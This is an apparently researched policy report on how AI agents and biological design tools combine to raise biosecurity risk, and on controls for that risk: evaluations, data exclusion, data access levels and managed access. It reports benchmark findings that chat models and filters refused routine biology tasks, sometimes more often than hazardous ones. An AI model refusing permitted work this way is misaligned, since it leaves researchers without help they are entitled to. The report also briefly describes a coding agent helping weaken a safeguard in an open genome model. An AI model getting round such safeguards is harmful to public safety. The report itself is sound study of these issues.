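The four open-weight models did worse, partly because two of them often stopped before finishing. When those two did finish, they scored 0.96 and 0.97 at running the design tool, at least as high as the experts. Their main problem on that task was stopping early, so an open-weight model that finishes more reliably could catch up quickly.

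All 15 models are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The refusals also hide what some of the stronger models could have done at the time, because a refusal reflects the developer's policy rather than the model's ability. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused everything, while Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, was one of the two top scorers. Counting refusals as failures would probably rank these two models in the wrong order.

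*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, including the more recent Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, by asking them to propose potentially hazardous changes to proteins. The researchers scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements, so they didn't have to make any proteins. Without tools, the average proposal scored 0.36 standard deviations above the average measured change. With tools and several rounds of revision, this rose to 0.48. The share of proposals that ranked in the most hazardous tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%.

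This is a modest gain, and some of it may come from the extra rounds rather than the tools. Wang and colleagues ran a version with extra rounds and no tools to separate the two effects, but the results were too noisy to use. They also found that five of the 15 models refused nothing, while Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 attempts. Its average on the other three was well above the average for all models, which is more evidence that refusal differs from inability.

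### Choosing a tool and getting it to run

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents on two more basic abilities, choosing a suitable tool and operating it. When the question named a function, such as designing a protein, and listed 53 tools, six of the seven agents chose a suitable one more than 80% of the time. Scores fell to roughly 30% to 70% when the question described a particular design goal instead. Some models refused many of those questions, which may also have been harder.

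To test whether the agents could operate scientific tools, the researchers gave them ESM3 and a second tool that forecasts how viruses evolve. One task, a harmless one, was to redesign the green fluorescent protein that ESM3's developers had used to demonstrate their model. Most agents could navigate and run the software, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake, such as a sequence of the wrong length. Lee and colleagues think someone who stayed involved and asked questions could have caught many of these mistakes, even without knowing the tool. An agent that is unreliable on its own may therefore still be quite useful to a person with modest training.

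The open-weight models did about as well as the hosted ones on the fluorescent protein task, though it was too simple to show which models were best. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the strongest, refused too many of the virus tasks for their ability to be measured. The study had no human comparison group, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the redesigned proteins would work.

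An attacker would also need more than the ability to run a tool. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that agents are good at coordinating software and robots but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work, so they don't lower barriers equally for everyone. A well-funded group with an automated laboratory could gain a lot from an agent, while a novice would still have to do the practical work that most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at.

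### Agents that modify or build tools

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (GovAI, April 2026), argues that coding agents could help people modify scientific tools or build new ones, as well as run existing ones. In a small trial, a coding agent helped one of the three researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, weaken a safeguard in an open genome model. They judged the actual risk to be low because other public models already performed better on the relevant tasks. But safeguards that work mainly because removing them takes skill will probably become less effective as coding agents improve.

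It is less clear how much agents will help people build dangerous tools from scratch. Small teams can already manage the programming. Three graduate students at MIT, for example, built Boltz-1 in four months. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But the Protein Data Bank, which it learned from, cost about $12 billion to assemble. If people can't build a dangerous tool because they lack suitable data, an agent that writes excellent code won't help them much. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be the main constraint, but expect this to vary between biological problems. Agents might also ease the constraint by collecting data now scattered across the appendices of papers.

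### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

Restrictions built into individual tools don't appear to be enough on their own. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop leading AI models, made preliminary recommendations for dealing with agents and tools together.

The Forum wants developers to evaluate agents and biological tools in combination. Evaluators would test whether an agent can choose tools, carry out long projects, improve its designs over several rounds and reconstruct a restricted tool from published papers. The last ability matters for release because keeping a tool's weights private achieves less if an agent can help someone build a substitute.

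Joint evaluation could easily become unmanageable. Testing 15 agents with all 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index's initial list would mean almost 17,000 pairs. Limiting the tests to the 13 tools that the index rates Red would reduce that to 195 pairs, a workload several organizations could share. The Forum also says that tools differ in risk, and that most analytical and defensive tools are not its main concern.

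Its second recommendation is to monitor what agents do as well as what users type. A worrying pattern may appear only across many steps, as an agent runs tools, writes code and downloads data. Anthropic has already faced a version of this problem. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests reached Claude through a platform that serves many life scientists. A single biology request can look legitimate even when it is part of a dangerous project. In a case like this, the chat company sees the requests, but the platform probably knows more about who sent them, so the two could judge the project better together than either could alone.

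The Forum also suggests trusted access, in which developers let verified people use agents with biological tools for defensive work before offering the combination more widely. For higher-risk projects, it mentions extra authorization, activity logs and human review.

These measures are sensible for hosted agents, but they are only suggestions, and the Forum doesn't say which findings should stop a release. Its members can't monitor an open-weight agent running on someone else's computer, and they don't control most of the tools. The Forum acknowledges that no single organization can manage these risks.

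### When chat models refuse ordinary biology

A chat company could avoid much of this trouble by refusing any request that resembles biological design. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also block a lot of ordinary research.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents refuse routine and hazardous scientific tasks. Specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The team tested 16 combinations of a chat model and agent software. Depending on the combination, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

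Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model processed the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The filters seem to react to words such as "pathogen", which people who study diseases can't avoid. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, some recognized slightly more of the hazards, but the filters blocked so many of these attempts that the improvement is still uncertain.

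Not all of the refusals were mistakes, because Wintermute and colleagues didn't choose the routine tasks to be perfectly safe, and a company could reasonably decline some of them when it doesn't know who is asking. The authors also have an interest in the result, because several work for companies that sell software or advice to biologists. One of them, Patrick Boyle, describes his "daily experience" of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

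People without that interest have had similar trouble. NTI's interviews suggested that safeguards often restrict beneficial uses of coding agents in biology. In the RAND study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused some attempts at the fluorescent-protein task when it ran inside one of the two agent programs. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scientist in Nigeria, where the government had asked researchers to develop a vaccine after a viral disease resurged. The scientist turned to three chat models for guidance but found that safeguards restricted the work.

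An expert in protein design loses relatively little when an agent refuses, because she can run the tool herself. A biologist with no programming experience and no colleague to ask loses more. She is the kind of scientist agents could help most, but to a chat company she can look much like the inexperienced attacker it wants to stop. Companies can better tell the two apart if they know who their users are, which is the main argument for trusted access. Without it, both may switch to an open-weight model that refuses less, where nobody monitors their requests.

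### Who decides about the combination?

Each organization controls part of what an agent can do with a scientific tool:

| Decision | Who can make it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent may do risky biological work, and for whom | The chat developer | Can't control copies of an open-weight model |
| Whether to publish a tool's weights | The tool developer | Can't control which agents people connect to it later |
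| Which users and agents to serve, and what to log | The host of the tool or platform | Can't see what people do with downloaded copies |
| Whether a particular agent and tool are acceptable together | Nobody has clear responsibility | No agreed threshold |
| Whether an old tool has become riskier because agents have improved | Nobody has clear responsibility | Can't recall published weights |

Chat developers have the most new work to do. Righetti and colleagues report that most leading companies test whether their models have dangerous biological knowledge or can help people use biological tools. No company seemed to be testing systematically whether its agents could help someone modify or build a dangerous tool. Google DeepMind would be a good candidate to start because it knows from experience what building a scientific model involves.

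Tool developers can no longer count on their software being hard to use. This changes nothing for the many low-risk tools. But a group that would publish a risky tool only because few people could operate it should first test whether a capable agent can. A group without the staff for this test could ask a chat company or a government laboratory to run it.

A host that offers an agent and several tools on one platform can see the whole project and require approval before a risky step, which neither developer can do alone. It also has to decide whether to pass a warning to the chat company, the tool's developer or the authorities, which is easier if they have agreed on this beforehand.

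The last two rows of the table are harder to assign. Without agreed limits even for single models, a good joint evaluation may not lead to a decision. Government research rules leave another gap. Cai and colleagues point out that the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research required reviews of certain federally funded laboratory experiments, but researchers could explore the same changes on a computer with little comparable review.

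The most awkward case is when agents improve after a tool has been published. Suppose a university publishes a design tool in 2024, after deciding that only a few hundred specialists could use it. Two years later, a company releases an agent that can run the tool for anyone. The university has no new release to review, and the company may never have heard of the tool. The company is better placed to act, because it can test its agent with the riskiest public tools before release and restrict the agent afterwards. But once an open-weight agent can run the tool just as well, the company's restriction will do little to prevent misuse. A group deciding today whether to publish a risky tool should therefore assume that its future users will have a capable agent with no safeguards.

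## What does removing dangerous training data achieve?

Removing dangerous training data can make a scientific model much worse at the tasks its developers worry about, and the model stays that way when people download it. The protection is incomplete, and removing the data mainly hinders scientists who study viruses for good reasons. The amount of protection depends on whether other people can get the missing data, so some researchers now want governments to control the most dangerous data as well.

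### Why data exclusion suits open models

The usual safeguards for chat models are refusals, which require a conversation, and filters, which require a host to run the model. Among the frontier language models with safeguards in Epoch AI's survey, 95% filter inputs or outputs during use and 62% restrict access. A university group that posts its model's weights online can't filter how the model is used or restrict who uses it.

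The group releasing a model can choose what the model learns. Excluding dangerous data before release affects every user equally, so the group doesn't have to check anyone's identity or pay for a server. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a 2026 podcast interview, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said that academics share and modify one another's models, and that the benefits of doing so have kept people from applying security measures to the models themselves. Pannu worked on Evo 2, and she and her colleagues turned to data because they wanted a safeguard that wouldn't interfere with this sharing.

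Excluding data also suits the way scientific models learn. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. A chat model can learn a subject from textbooks, news stories and online discussions, so removing one source may change little. A genome model learns only from genomes, so if its developers leave out a group of viruses, its predictions about them have to be based on the other genomes in its training data.

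### Evo 2

Evo 2's developers kept the genomes of bacteriophages but left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes. The Arc Institute says it excluded these "for safety reasons". In *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, Iraola Iribarren quotes the team as wanting to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

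The team published the training data along with the model, and people had downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times by March 2026. The dataset leaves out the same viruses, so publishing it didn't undo the exclusion.

In the developers' own tests, Evo 2's performance on the tasks they were worried about was "effectively random", but the model remained useful for other work. Researchers have since used it to study genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease and to identify harmful variants in farm animals.

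The exclusion mainly hurts virologists. It goes far beyond dangerous viruses, also covering viruses of crops and insects and the harmless ones that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. A plant scientist studying a virus that stunts tomatoes or a researcher designing a vaccine would probably get poor predictions from Evo 2. A narrower exclusion would have hindered less research, but the model might then have learned about human viruses from their relatives in other species.

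It is hard to say exactly how much excluding the viruses helped or hurt, because the team didn't train a second Evo 2 with them included, which would have been expensive. Protein models also tend to do worse on viral proteins than on cellular ones, so some of Evo 2's weakness might have been there anyway.

### ESM3

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 as a small open version and larger hosted ones. Epoch AI reports that the company removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the open version's training data. According to Pannu, the company compared this version with one trained without the filtering, and the filtered version did worse on the same virus-related tasks.

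This is better evidence that the missing data caused the weakness than Evo 2's results are. The effect also seems smaller, since Bloomfield and colleagues write that the exclusion "noticeably reduced" ESM3's performance on virus benchmarks, a weaker claim than "effectively random". But the two models do different jobs and their developers removed different data, so the gap is hard to interpret.

Pannu says both teams wanted to share their models without spreading the ability to design viruses. EvolutionaryScale's filtering is more convincing evidence of that motive than its hosting, because hosting also protects a product. The company gained nothing obvious by making its free model worse at virology.

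Releasing two versions of a model could also reduce the harm to science from removing data. A developer could train the open version without the sensitive data and offer a hosted version trained with it to virologists whose work it had checked. But those virologists would then depend on the developer to keep the service running, which they normally wouldn't with an open model.

### What exclusion can't prevent

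The main limitation of removing dangerous data is that later fine-tuning can restore part of what the developers excluded. Epoch AI therefore warns that a model with a documented safeguard could still be used for harm.

But a model can do better on a prediction test and still be unable to produce a usable harmful design. Even in the bacteriophage study, most of the designs failed. The prediction results show that excluding dangerous data is not a permanent barrier, but they don't show how much help an attacker would get.

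Some experts also doubt that a model needs the missing data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review, reports that they argue design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. In her interview, Pannu raised the similar possibility that a model that had learned the general rules of biology might fill in a small gap by itself. Evo 2 and the open ESM3 apparently couldn't, at least without further training, but their developers tested only these two models. A more capable successor might need less direct evidence, so each new model would need its own test.

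### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI tried something similar with a chat model in October 2026, with a much smaller effect. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot didn't want the release to extend what freely available models could do.

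Moonshot compared versions of its model trained with and without the material on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

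The cut achieved Moonshot's fairly modest aim on this test, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. However, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that even after the cut, Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks.

The skill seems to have come mostly from ordinary training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's explanation that the skill grew as the company trained the model further, partly because the general data included security material. Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake in it and write working code already has most of what it needs to exploit the mistake.

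This is an imperfect guide to biology for two reasons. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The cuts therefore came after the model had learned a great deal, whereas Evo 2 was never trained on the excluded viruses. Moonshot also wanted to keep an ability very close to the one it was trying to reduce, since customers buy Kimi to write code. But Evo 2's developers could accept a model that was poor at an entire branch of virology.

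The tests also measured different things. Moonshot checked whether its model could complete whole tasks within three attempts, while most of the evidence on Evo 2 and ESM3 comes from predictions about sequences. There is no way to convert a drop of 9.5 percentage points on Moonshot's test into a drop on sequence prediction.

Kimi's result therefore doesn't show that exclusion fails for genome models. It is a better warning for chat companies that might try to remove dangerous biology from their training data. Much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary biology that a useful chat model has to learn, so their results could be closer to Kimi's than to Evo 2's.

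### Biosecurity Data Levels

Developers who exclude data currently decide for themselves which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". Data excluded from one model also remains available to everyone else, including people who want to adapt that model.

Doni Bloomfield, who led the 2024 proposal for government review of a few models, has since worked with Pannu and others on a way to control the data instead. Their paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026), proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The numbering resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate, so data at level 3 need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

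Bloomfield and colleagues give the details in a companion paper. The conditions build on one another, so someone using level 3 data would also have to meet most of the requirements for levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Data | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genomes | An account, with a record of who uses what |
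| 2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | A verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval for a particular use, within a secure system |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

Most of what Evo 2's developers left out would be only level 1 data. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a virus's genome less sensitive than data linking the genome to what the virus does, because cells and organisms are so complicated that a sequence alone is a poor guide to the virus's behavior. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do. If future models can predict dangerous traits without data from levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues would have to revise the levels.

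At the two highest levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments, where they would send their code to the data instead of downloading a copy. Staff or software would check the results before the results left the environment. Britain already does this with medical records through OpenSAFELY, which Pannu says lets researchers study data on 95% of the population without seeing anyone's private records.

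Bloomfield and colleagues want these environments to prevent users from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. A laboratory that used only level 0 data could publish its weights as it does now, but one that trained on level 4 data could not. But they expect that securing the most dangerous data would reduce the need to restrict other models, because open models would be harder to adapt for harm.

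### Why the levels would cover so little

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would be at level 0. She has no count to base this on, because nobody keeps a complete list of the relevant datasets. She thinks the top two levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer, and that those with the most sensitive data probably limit access already.

The rules would apply only to newly created data, because governments can't recall a dataset that people all over the world have copied. They have a better chance of controlling data that a laboratory hasn't yet published. Measuring what a virus does takes money, equipment and skill, so far fewer people can produce this data, and would need regulating, than can download a model.

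### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules and update them regularly. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the more worrying types of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

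The authors designed these steps partly in response to problems at the US National Institutes of Health. Its committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and applicants have little chance to appeal. The agency also funds much of the research it oversees, and its biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions it funds. The new rules would also cover private companies, although the authors think the agency could start with its own grant holders if Congress didn't act.

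An independent board would probably be more consistent than developers acting alone, but it would need very precise rules. The authors criticize existing policies for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, yet they define their own levels in nearly the same words. They intend the board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Writing those lists is the hardest part of the work, and nobody has done it yet.

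### What the 100 researchers supported

Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, and Iraola Iribarren described it as an open letter from them. According to the *Science* article, however, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to keep AI from being used for bioweapons and other deliberate harm, after a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. That appeal called for a system of data access control, and Bloomfield and colleagues then expanded on it.

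The signatures therefore show considerable support for controlling some data, but they don't show support for these five levels or the proposed board. Four of the *Science* authors also joined the appeal, including Michael Imperiale of the National Academies committee.

### Objections

Critics quoted in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* worry that restrictions would slow science and harm international collaboration. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. The proposal would affect new genomes relatively lightly, since level 1 requires little more than an account, but scientists would face much more paperwork at the higher levels.

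An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the University of Virginia academic who wrote about tenure committees, considers how such controls would have affected the response in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of the laboratory studies from those months might have been at level 3 or 4.

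Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. The academic likes the proposal overall but points out that experts would have had to grant this exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. One solution would be to lift restrictions automatically whenever health authorities report a new human virus. The data would then stay public permanently even if the outbreak turned out to be minor, but that seems a smaller risk than delaying a vaccine.

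The restrictions are also hard to enforce. Anyone who gets a copy of restricted data could post it, and the hidden markers that might identify the source of a leak don't yet work reliably. Data also cross borders easily, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu is fairly hopeful about this because a pandemic would threaten China as much as the United States. She also thinks that even minor barriers would help against individuals and small groups, who can now download most data anonymously.

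The levels would do nothing about data already public. For example, they wouldn't make Evo 2's exclusion harder to reverse, because the viruses its developers left out are in existing databases. The proposal's value depends mainly on future datasets being much more dangerous than current ones. This is plausible, since laboratories are automating their experiments and can measure far more variants than before, but the benefit would arrive slowly.

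NTI also wants to concentrate on the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years. It says nobody yet knows whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether broader controls would be needed. Developers could help answer this by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular dataset, as EvolutionaryScale did. If leaving out the data makes little difference to what a model can do, there is not much reason to restrict access to it.

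## How would managed access to a scientific model work?

The developer would assess how risky the model is and check users more strictly for riskier models. People who want to use the model through a hosted service would face lighter checks than people who want the weights. Carter and Butchello developed this scheme in January 2026 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. Managed access could help when a developer can't exclude risky data from training. For example, a team building a model for vaccine research may need data that another developer would leave out, but it can still control who uses the model.

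Chat-model companies already run managed access programmes, but university groups rarely do, largely because nobody pays them to. There is little evidence yet on whether checking users reduces misuse.

### Four levels of risk

Carter and Butchello give each risk level two sets of rules, one for the full model and one for hosted access.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the code, data and weights | Who may use a hosted version |
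|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses to avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
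| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Above level 1, a developer that hosts its model can use the checks for the level below. The developer can watch what people do and cut off their access, so it needs to know less about them in advance.

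To choose a level, a developer starts with how someone could misuse the model. Carter and Butchello provide a list of scenarios for eight kinds of tool, which they adapted from the Global Risk Index. Three things can then raise the level:

- The developer trained or tested the model with new experimental data, so it may have abilities that nobody could get from public data.
- The model produces working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if a laboratory has confirmed that they work.
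- The model is general, meaning that it works across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

Ideally, specialists in weapons development would also estimate how likely an attacker using the model would be to succeed. Most developers don't know any, so the list and the three factors are a substitute. They leave so much to judgment that two careful laboratories could easily put the same model at different levels.

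The scheme is stricter than it looks, because only level 1 models may be published in full. Evo 2 closely resembles the level 2 example, since it was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Under these rules, the Arc Institute would have had to check people before letting them download it. The 2024 proposal for government review would not have affected Evo 2. The bacteriophage project has since shown that Evo 2 can help produce working designs, which supports level 3, although the developers' exclusion of human viruses supports a lower level. A host could tighten its checks after a result like the bacteriophage project's, but a developer could not do so once the model was public.

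None of the three factors directly covers whether people can already download something just as good, though the one about new data partly does. A developer should consider that question separately before it starts vetting users.

### What the developer checks

The checks build on one another. To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a connection to an institution or group with an interest in biological AI. An institutional email address is the simplest proof of that connection, but membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation would also be enough. The developer can check the website of any institution it hasn't heard of.

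Before accepting that someone has a reason to use the model, the developer further verifies their identity through a video call or government identification. It also looks for signs that the person is part of the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks, and asks for proof of biosecurity training if a suitable course exists.

For a specific project, the developer asks for documents such as a grant award and may contact a second person at the institution who knows about the plans.

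Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this approach from companies that make synthetic DNA. Those companies go further for their riskiest orders and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Lighter checks make sense for software because a model supplies a design, not the material. Carter and Butchello think a model connected to laboratory robots might need more oversight.

The licence also changes with the level. A level 1 model can have an ordinary open-source licence. Recipients of a level 2 model may pass it on only to other legitimate users, and recipients of a level 3 or 4 model may not pass it on at all. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature instead of a click on "I agree". They also mention a technical alternative, in which approved users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents them from downloading a copy.

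### Two ways to use a gene-therapy model

The level 3 example is a model trained on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry healthy genes into patients' cells. Many people are already immune to the natural versions, so the treatment may not work for them. The model designs variants that avoid this immunity. Carter and Butchello think it is unlikely to work for other viruses. Such a narrow model is presumably at level 3 because the ability to avoid immunity, though medically useful in a harmless virus, would be alarming in a dangerous one.

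Suppose a researcher at a children's hospital wants to use a scientific model to treat an inherited eye disease. If she applies for the weights, the developer confirms her hospital email address, talks to her by video, looks up her publications and asks why she needs the model. She signs a licence that forbids her to share it. She can then fine-tune the model on the hospital's unpublished results without sending them outside the hospital, but the developer will not see how she uses the model after that.

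If she chooses the hosted version, the developer only has to confirm who she is and where she works. She could start designing variants that afternoon, without buying any chips. The host keeps a record of her requests. If her account suddenly sends thousands of requests, or asks for something unrelated to this family of viruses, the host can ask her about it or stop the model from answering.

Most users would probably be happier with the hosted version. A few would need the weights, such as a rival developer who wants to check the published results or a company that can't send its data to anyone else. Some interfaces let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. That would satisfy some of this group, but the host would then have to monitor the fine-tuning too.

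Carter and Butchello admit that most methods for monitoring scientific models are underdeveloped. A host can easily count requests, but recognizing a worrying series of protein designs is much harder. A host that raises too many false alarms will annoy its users without learning much.

### Know your customer

Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a similar scheme for biological AI, with three layers. They argue that no software can reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the organization hosting a model should judge whether it trusts the person designing the protein.

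First, researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms their identity and purpose and vouches for them. The model's host decides which institutions it trusts and can demand more of them for riskier models. It also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

Second, the host compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match leads to a review, not an automatic ban. If a researcher has said she is developing an influenza vaccine, the host would expect some of her designs to resemble influenza proteins. She would need to explain the same designs if she had said she was studying mitochondria.

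Third, the host looks for patterns over months, such as repeated matches or work that drifts away from the stated purpose. A person, not a program, decides whether to suspend the account.

Feldman and colleagues' scheme differs from the NTI scheme mainly in who does the vetting. Carter and Butchello leave it to the developer or a platform, while Feldman and colleagues give most of it to universities and other employers, which already know their staff and run biosafety committees. This would mean less work for a small group that hosts a model. But universities would take on extra work and some of the blame for any misuse, so a cautious one might refuse to sponsor visitors or independent researchers. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a sign of possible risk, even though the university might only be worried about legal liability.

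Feldman and colleagues also suggest that hosts share a list of banned users, so that someone who loses access to one model can't move to another. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access too. This would be a strong deterrent, but a mistaken ban could shut a scientist out of much of her field, and they leave the appeals process to each host. Hosts should probably agree on a common appeals process before they share a list.

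The scheme works only for hosted models. Feldman and colleagues say that developers would have to stop open-sourcing the tools it covers. They name RFdiffusion among the tools whose hosts could start checking users immediately, but anyone can avoid the checks by downloading it. The checks would therefore be most useful for new, unpublished models.

Hosts could adopt all of this without a new law. If they don't, Feldman and colleagues suggest that US funding agencies make it a condition of grants. For the riskiest models, a federal agency could vet researchers itself, which they consider the most rigorous option but also the hardest to set up.

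### Lessons from six case studies

Carter and Butchello based their scheme partly on interviews at six organizations, which they don't name:

- a small international organization with sensitive material from a study of DNA screening
- a small foundation that pays for biological datasets for training AI
- a US national laboratory that develops biodefence tools
- an international collaboration on vaccines
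- a funder that also builds its own biological models
- a group at a US national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States

Three of the six had not finished designing their systems, so the interviews are better evidence of what makes managed access difficult than of how well it works.

Money was the most obvious difficulty for the smaller organizations. The foundation checks users mainly so that the scientists who produced its data can publish first. It gives access to people it already knows, who request a password by email. Even this simple arrangement required a lot of time and legal fees, because each group of scientists wanted different licence terms. Several interviewees asked for standard licences.

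Most of the organizations also had to improvise their risk assessments. The biodefence laboratory gathered its own panel of experts because it knew of no established method. It ended up with several tiers of access, publishing some tools, sharing others with vetted partners, and letting outsiders use its most sensitive systems only in person and under supervision. The epidemic modellers' government sponsor told them to restrict the model, and they thought they would have struggled to decide this alone.

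The epidemic modellers run the most closed system of the six. When a federal agency has a question, they run the model themselves and brief the agency on the results, so no outsider uses it. This is secure, but few journals will publish results from a model that readers can't obtain. The modellers thought a standard scheme designed with journals' help could solve this problem.

Interviewees also worried about fairness. An institutional email address, a list of publications and a well-known employer are easy to check, but they favour people at rich, established universities. A capable scientist at a two-year-old company or a small institute in a poor country may have none of them. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decisions. Flexible criteria and human review would be fairer but would cost more.

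Another interviewee pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A host could reduce this problem by keeping only the information it needs and saying who can see it.

### The DNA-screening data

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, use managed access for data and software from a study in *Science*. The study examined whether DNA makers' screening software recognizes sequences that AI has redesigned. Carter and Butchello report that the study team thought some of the data and software could help people get around the screening, so readers have to apply for access to that part.

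The small international organization in the case studies seems to be part of the same project. When Carter and Butchello interviewed its staff, it was planning to ask applicants for proof of identity, a link to the life sciences and a reasonable explanation of why they wanted the material. Users would also sign an agreement whose terms depended on which files they asked for. The organization expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay lawyers to check the agreements and the export rules.

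This case is relatively easy because the people with the best reason to want the material are the few who build or study screening software. A popular protein-design model has users in thousands of laboratories, whose work ranges from snakebite treatments to laundry enzymes. Its host would have far more applications to read and would find it much harder to tell which were odd.

### OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind

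OpenAI has published unusually detailed terms for GPT-Rosalind, although it is a chat model with extra training in biology rather than a specialized scientific model. At first, only organizations in the United States could apply. OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September 2026 and began charging its published prices on 5 October, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

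OpenAI vets organizations first and lets them choose their own users. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form required a legitimate scientific purpose with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The person applying also had to pass a government ID check. These requirements go beyond what Carter and Butchello would ask about an institution even at level 4, and a five-person laboratory might struggle to meet them.

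OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access as of late November 2026. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reading papers and analysing data, and comes with stricter monitoring. Research is for more advanced biology and includes the newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization with Discovery access must go through another review to get Research access. In both tiers, approved organizations may use the model only for their own internal work, so a company can't build it into a product for customers.

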